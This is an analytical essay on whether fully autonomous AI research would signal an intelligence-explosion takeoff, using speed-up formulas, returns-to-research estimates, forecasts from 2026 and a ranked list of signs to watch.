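Suppose researchers spend 20% of their time choosing experiments and 80% carrying them out, and AI then takes over the second part and does it instantly. The researchers can now spend all their time choosing, so they get through five times as many experiments. In general, if people do a fraction h of the work at a fixed speed, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/h, however good the AI becomes. This limit rises to 20 times if people do 5% of the work, and disappears if they do none.

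If AI is fast but not instant, the formula becomes

speed-up = 1 ÷ [h + (1 − h) ÷ s]

where s is how many times faster than people AI does its share.

| Share of the original work that people still do | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

Removing the last share of human work matters greatly only if AI is already far faster than people at the rest. The last column best supports the takeoff claim, because there the final 1% of human work limits the overall speed-up. If AI is only 10 times as fast as people, removing that 1% raises the speed-up from 9.2 to 10, a change too small to notice.

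The calculation leaves out the time that experiments take on a limited supply of chips. If experiments take 30% of research time and can't go faster, research without people can speed up by a factor of at most 3.3. If people still do another 5%, the limit is 2.9, so removing them would make little difference.

It also assumes that people keep working in the same way. If researchers learned to approve a list of ten experiments in the time they used to spend on one, their share of the original work would fall from 20% to 2%. The maximum speedup would rise from 5 times to 50 times, with the same researchers still involved. Speed also doesn't measure quality. The agents in the two-paper experiment finished their papers without researchers, but the reviewers rejected both.

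### Why the crossover could matter more

The 1/h limit applies when AI has to wait for people. If AI can do the same work as people, its output adds to theirs. AI hardly affects the total while its share is tiny, but once its output is about equal to people's, the total starts to grow at close to AI's rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make this argument about research in general in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They estimate that total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as people's.

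This could be abrupt. In an invented example, people's research effort starts at 100 units and grows by 4% a year, while AI's starts at 1 unit and grows tenfold a year.

| Year | People | AI | Total | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 104 | 10 | 114 | 13% |
| 2 | 108 | 100 | 208 | 83% |
| 3 | 112 | 1,000 | 1,112 | 434% |

In this example, no people leave the research, and AI's own growth rate stays constant. Research effort takes off around year 2, when people still do about half the work. The takeoff is well under way by the time their share is small enough for the system to look autonomous.

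The choice between the crossover and full autonomy as a sign of takeoff depends on whether AI can do the human part of research or has to wait for people to do it. At present it mostly has to wait, because people still choose what to work on. The last share of the work done by people therefore matters more than it did in the example. It would matter less if AI learned to choose research projects even moderately well.

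### Does each gain bring the next one sooner?

Removing people from research could speed it up once without starting a process that keeps accelerating. For research to keep accelerating, each improvement has to make the next one come sooner, even though the easiest ideas are found first.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates the two forces with AIs that write research papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and progress slows. If it takes three, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

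Researchers summarise this with a number, r, the doublings of software capability per doubling of cumulative research input. Capability here means how much research the software can do on a fixed set of chips. To double it, cumulative research input has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AIs now do research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

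2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table assumes that AI does all the research and that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling takes | First four doublings, in months | Time to become 16 times as capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | About 15 months |
| 1 | Equally long | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 months |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 6, 12, 24, 48 | 90 months |

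Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is therefore too strong. Each machine could design a better one, with each step taking twice as long as the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection, that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input becomes a bottleneck.

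The published evidence doesn't settle whether r is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research input. They put both at threefold a year, which makes r about 1. But the studies they review report efficiency growth from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold, for the whole development process. With the same growth in research input, r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1. Separate estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models also fall on both sides of 1, with wide uncertainty.

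Even an r above 1 might not be enough for progress to accelerate. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out that the simple model treats thinking as the only input to research. Experiments probably matter too, and better software may not reduce the computing power they need. If thinking and experiments are equally important, doubling the AI workforce with the same supply of experiments raises research output by only 41%. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if r exceeds 2.

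Experiments use a lot of computing power. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and experiments used most of the rest. Attempts to measure how far extra labour can make up for fewer experiments have been inconclusive. As an inexpensive way to learn more, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

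The supply of computing power needn't stay fixed, though. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) describes, alongside the technological loop, an economic one in which higher output pays for more research. Within a single company, better models bring in revenue, which buys chips for the next models. This loop can strengthen acceleration while people still run everything. But World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* notes that if the loops are only just strong enough to cause an explosion, it could take decades to show up in output.

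### How long one round takes

An AI also needs time to train and test its successor. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one round of this feedback loop the generation time. If this time can never fall below some minimum, such as a month, capability can still grow at an ever faster rate, but it can't approach infinity by a fixed date, contrary to what many simple models predict.

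The generation time depends on what is being improved. Ord puts it at decades for a successor to today's chip-making technology, months for better pre-training (a model's initial large training run), and seconds for a better harness. He expects the fastest loops to run out of gains soon if everything else stays the same, because a harness can improve a fixed model's performance only so much.

He sketches a plausible explosion in phases. At first, humans do the research and growth is steadily exponential. As AI takes over, the generation time shrinks and the growth rate climbs. Once research is fully automated, the generation time reaches its minimum and growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate. Eventually growth levels off as the system nears some limit.

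In this sketch, the growth rate rises while AI is replacing people and stops rising once it has replaced them. Full autonomy in AI research would then mark the end of the acceleration, although capability would be growing faster than ever. Ord offers this only as one plausible path, but it is the opposite of what the takeoff claim implies.

### Where the link between autonomy and takeoff breaks

Progress can accelerate while people are still involved. The best evidence is METR's November estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR attributes most of the change to AI that mainly assists researchers. If a doubling is sharp enough to count as takeoff, takeoff has begun at Anthropic without full autonomy. Forethought also expects AI to speed up research before it can do all of it, since people can concentrate on the tasks that remain.

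People might even stay involved throughout a takeoff. A law could require a person to approve every training run after AI could do the rest alone. Cunningham and colleagues make this distinction between research that AI could automate and research that companies have automated. Checking whether people are still involved would not tell the two apart.

AI could also be fully autonomous but very slow. Forethought considers a case in which the first AI able to do all AI research needs thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's. Ten million such AIs would do only as much as a few thousand human experts. Costs would probably fall later, but research might be no more productive on the day AI stopped needing human researchers than it was the day before.

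An independent AI may also run out of improvements it can find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it clears them without supervision and then has nothing left to pick. Such an agent would be fully autonomous at the research it can do, but progress would still stall.

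Acceleration can be hard to see from the outside as well. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) proposes a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. The effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and fades if it is below 1. AI research can pass this threshold before anyone notices faster progress, just as a new outbreak can be spreading while there are still few cases. Progress can also be fast below the threshold, for example because a company keeps buying chips. As research gets harder, the number can fall below 1 again, ending the acceleration even if AI still works without people.

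### Cotra's six milestones

In a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecasts rough dates for adequacy, parity and supremacy in AI research and AI production.

| Milestone | When Cotra expects it |
|---|---|
| AI research adequacy | Within a couple of years, if it hasn't already happened |
| AI research parity | Perhaps another couple of years later |
| AI research supremacy | Within one more year |
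| AI production adequacy, then parity and supremacy | Afterwards, as companies install AI in more places and build enough machines for it to operate |

Counting from 2026, research adequacy would come by about 2028, parity by about 2030 and supremacy by about 2031. She expects progress to accelerate massively at research parity, because AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, though losing the human researchers would still set research back. AI that could run the physical economy without people comes later still, so on her forecast full autonomy follows takeoff by years or at least months.

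The weakest step in the argument is from parity to massive acceleration. Millions of AI researchers would speed up research much less if they all had to share the same chips or wait for the same few people. The work that still needs humans at parity could be what limits the rest. She could answer that companies would by then have a strong reason to automate that work, which would explain why she expects supremacy only a year later.

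### The dispute in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him.

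A paper published the same month was more tentative. Its more than 20 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they say some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. That would be a large change, but somebody would still have to decide which projects in a research programme are worth months of work.

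Anthony Aguirre thinks AI research is getting closer to full autonomy, and calls pursuing it "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, is less alarmed. He says people have used one generation of models to write code for the next for years, and that attempts to get models to train better models have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, describes the same split between observers who see the start of Good's feedback loop and those who see a tool like a spreadsheet or a modern programming language.

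Thickstun and Anthropic may disagree less about the facts than it seems. Thickstun's examples fit the loose meaning of "recursive self-improvement" mentioned earlier, while Anthropic calls a system that can fully build its own successor "full" recursive self-improvement, so both can be right about what is happening now. Besides the loose and strict meanings, METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) lists a third, in which feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

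Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask whether AI progress shows a *self-sustaining acceleration*. This means that better AI would be enough to speed up progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. In simplified form, their condition is

r × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI from better algorithms) > 1

The measure of AI capability used here is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. With r at 1 and the last factor at about 6.5, the middle factor has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

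Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

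They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which strengthens the conclusion. A gain in people's output also overstates the gain in research, because research needs more than labour. But an average over 16 points could hide a much larger return on the latest few. For instance, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the jump from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Anthropic's employees later reported a 12-fold gain from their best internal model. At 15% a point, a gain that large would take about 18 points. The model was probably more than 18 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since Opus 4.8 was already 16 points ahead. So even this optimistic estimate probably implies an average gain below the threshold of 15% a point.

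The threshold depends on r, whose value is uncertain. If r were 2, each point would need to add only about 8%, and the rough estimate of 9% would already exceed the threshold. If r were 0.5, each point would need to add about 31%. The calculation is useful for deciding what companies should measure, but we can't use it to confidently rule out that the threshold has been crossed. Two of the paper's authors wrote in METR's note that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

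An acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to begin in work that software can check, such as programming and mathematics, than across the economy. Even in those fields, it could end quickly. If a program already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency, and progress then depends on other parts that AI may be worse at improving.

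Forecasts of what comes next concern different events. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and skilled forecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute combines the chips used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor autonomously. Clark's forecast requires an AI that can work alone, while the August forecast requires only much faster progress, whether or not people are involved.

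*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) uses a milestone close to parity with humans in a single occupation: the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median forecast for reaching it is mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's is mid-2030. These forecasts are unstable, since three months earlier their medians were late 2029 and early 2032.

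Takeoff models can look more reliable than their inputs justify. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies. The reader accepted that crude estimates can be useful when nothing better exists, but worried that others would mistake formal presentation for evidence.

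### Signs to watch, from strongest to weakest

A judge could watch for these signs that takeoff has begun, listed in order of how directly they bear on the question.

| Rank | Sign | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Progress keeps speeding up after allowing for growth in staff and computing power | Appears late and depends on how people measure capability |
| 2 | Each gain in capability raises research productivity by more than the threshold | The threshold is uncertain, and companies publish few of the data |
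| 3 | AI research continues at full speed for months without researchers | Could come long after takeoff, or without one |
| 4 | The time from one generation of models to the next keeps shrinking | Companies can release models sooner without improving them as much |
| 5 | AI makes difficult research gains more cheaply than people | May hold only for problems that are easy to check |
| 6 | Companies use much more AI per researcher | Shows use, not results |
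| 7 | An executive announces AGI or recursive self-improvement | Often comes without a definition or a test |

The top sign needs a measure of capability chosen in advance, because a change of scale can create or remove an acceleration. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady rate on the usual rating scale, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The judge should therefore check whether a claimed acceleration appears on more than one reasonable scale. METR's time horizons are a poor choice because, as Ord notes, an infinite horizon would mean only that a model never failed at a certain kind of task.

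The second sign could give earlier warning, for the reason Burtsev gives. People judge their own productivity badly, so detecting this sign requires an experiment in which some teams get the newer model, others get the older one, and tasks are assigned at random.

Full autonomy in AI research ranks third as evidence that takeoff has begun, because it removes the human limit on speed but doesn't show how fast the AI works or whether each gain helps produce the next. It becomes much stronger evidence if the AI is also far faster than people and doesn't have to wait for chips.

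Ord wants AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If the generation time fell from six months to three while each new model improved as much as before, progress would be twice as fast. If each model improved only half as much, the rate of progress would stay the same.

METR has tried to measure the fifth sign with a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1% of speed took people about 16 hours of work, costing about $2,500, but it stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, started from a highly optimised version and have made only small contributions so far. People had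 spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, so a cheap AI that often failed could still end up making improvements for less money than people do.

AI use per researcher is easier to track, but also easier to misinterpret. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 by late August. Much of the increase came after late July, when Willison guesses staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Researchers may have spent more because the new model was more useful, or simply because it cost more to run.
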